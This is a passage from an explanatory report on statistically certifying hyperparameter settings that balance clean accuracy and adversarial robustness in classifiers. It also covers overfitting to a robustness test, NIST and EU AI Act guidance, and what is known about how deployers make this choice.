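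1. Fix the candidate settings, the highest acceptable error α and an acceptable probability of failure δ.
2. Score each of the K candidates on n examples that played no part in training.
3. For each candidate, test the hypothesis that its true error is above α. If its measured error is e, below α, the p-value is at most exp(−2n(α − e)²). Otherwise it is 1.
4. Certify the candidates with a p-value of δ/K or less.
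5. Choose among the certified candidates by any criterion, such as clean accuracy.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified setting has a true error of at most α. The fourth step divides δ by K because the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of tests. In Farzaneh and Simeone's example, 50 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of a false success, have a 39.5% chance of producing at least one false success.

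The method can also handle two limits at once. Each setting then gets the larger of its two p-values, so it has to pass both tests. Suppose the team wants at least 90% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy, with δ = 10%. D meets both limits on the validation data. But with five settings and 1,000 examples, a measured error must be 4.4 points below its limit to pass. D's clean error is only one point below, and the test certifies none of the five. An exact binomial test, which needs a smaller margin, wouldn't certify D either. If the team could accept 86% clean accuracy, D would pass. With 10,000 examples, the required margin would shrink to 1.4 points.

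Dividing δ by K makes the test very strict when there are many candidates. Pareto testing avoids this by using half the examples to find the Pareto front and rank its settings by how likely they are to meet the limits. It then tests the settings in that order on the other half, each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. For 256 candidates and 1,000 examples, this reduces the required margin from 6.3 points to 4.8, even though the test uses only half the examples. For five candidates, the margin would increase slightly.

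### What the guarantee leaves out

Farzaneh and Simeone illustrate the method on pictures of clothing, comparing 12 settings of a simple classifier with a maximum error of 20% and a δ of 20%. They report that, over 100 random splits of the data, ordinary tuning chose a setting that exceeded the maximum error in 53% of runs, compared with 3% for learn-then-test.

These figures are hard to interpret. Both methods chose the setting with the lowest measured error, but the tested method chose only among certified settings. The setting with the lowest error always has the smallest p-value, so the two methods should agree whenever the test certifies anything, and the tested method could have avoided failures only by declining to choose. It is also unclear why ordinary tuning failed so often, because the best setting had an error of 16.1% in the one run reported in detail. The experiment therefore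 offers little support for the claim that the method finds better settings. The test does add a reason to reject all the candidates when the evidence is weak.

The guarantee assumes that the examples are independent draws from the same source as future inputs, so it doesn't cover a new hospital, a new camera or a shortcut feature that stops predicting the label. For robust accuracy, it applies only to the attack used in the test, and a certified setting may break its limit under a better attack that finds harmful changes the first one missed. For a linear classifier, the certificate can use the exact worst case instead, which covers every attack within the perturbation budget.

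Farzaneh and Simeone write mainly about settings that people can change after training, such as the confidence a model needs before it answers, because retraining a large model for every candidate setting would take too much computation. The same statistics also apply to training settings, as in their clothing example, which compares classifiers trained with different penalties.

### Overfitting the robustness test

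Repeatedly choosing hyperparameter settings with the same robustness test makes its scores less reliable, just as repeated tuning does for clean accuracy. Scoring the settings on more images reduces the part of the scores' error that comes from chance.

More images don't help if the search finds settings that make the attack fail without making the model robust. For example, a search that maximises robust accuracy under a gradient attack would favour penalties weak enough to mask the gradient. Carlini and colleagues warn that a model can overfit to the attack it trains against, so that testing with the same attack overstates its robustness. The warning also applies to tuning, because tuning uses the attack's results to shape the model.

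The safest approach is to keep a final test that has no influence on the choice of hyperparameters. It should use new examples and a different kind of attack, such as one that doesn't rely on gradients. Carlini and colleagues note that adding an almost identical attack is of little use. If the chosen setting does much worse on the final test, the team shouldn't try the runner-up on it, because that would make the final test part of the search.

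Learn-then-test doesn't remove this problem. Its guarantee requires the team to fix the candidates without looking at the test examples, so a team that adds settings after seeing the results needs new examples. Farzaneh and Simeone also describe e-values, an alternative to p-values that lets a team check its results as new examples arrive and stop at any time. E-values don't correct for testing with a weak attack.

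### Official guidance and the law

In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. The report says that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do worse on adversarial robustness and fairness, and that optimising for robustness can lower accuracy and fairness. It finds no mathematically best trade-off in most cases. It suggests looking for the Pareto front and comparing defences on a plot of it, but notes that the plot can't rank two models when each is better on one measure.

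*AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a set of slides about the report, calls it impossible to maximise all these qualities at once, while the report says only that it may not be possible. The report's wording fits the evidence better, since researchers still disagree about whether accuracy and robustness have to conflict.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and some safety functions in regulated products. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article sets no minimum score and no rate for trading accuracy against robustness. A provider that chose setting A would probably have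 to explain why 30% robust accuracy was appropriate for the intended use, and a break-even calculation could be part of that explanation.

Article 15 also mentions technical redundancy, such as backup systems, as a way to achieve robustness. Redundant information inside a model is a less dependable safeguard. Vassilev and colleagues report that models that combine several types of input, such as images and text, don't necessarily withstand an attack on just one type, even when the others contain the same information. Training such models on clean data alone doesn't seem to help.

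These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

### What deployers actually do

There is very little evidence about how organisations make this choice. No survey or interview study found so far reports how deployers weigh clean accuracy against robustness when tuning a model, or how often they measure robustness before choosing. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave aside how organisations should decide whether to use a system given the known attacks and defences. They say that some developers of generative models now test for attacks before release, but a test done after tuning may lead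 them to reject a model without affecting how they chose its hyperparameters.

Researchers' descriptions suggest that most people tune for a single metric. Das and colleagues say that users of the lasso typically choose its penalty by cross-validated prediction error, and Farzaneh and Simeone describe searching for the best average performance as the usual approach. Neither group measured how common these practices are. Published results don't reliably show this either, since Franceschi and colleagues note that papers quite often omit the hyperparameters used.

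Studies that traded accuracy for robustness used very different rules. Zimmer and Karame accepted a loss of about five points of clean accuracy, while Duesterwald and colleagues allowed up to 14. Demontis and colleagues used a weighted sum that rewarded even model weights rather than measured robustness. These rules were chosen for experiments, so they show only that researchers have no standard for how much accuracy to give up for robustness. People who deploy models and face real consequences may choose quite differently.
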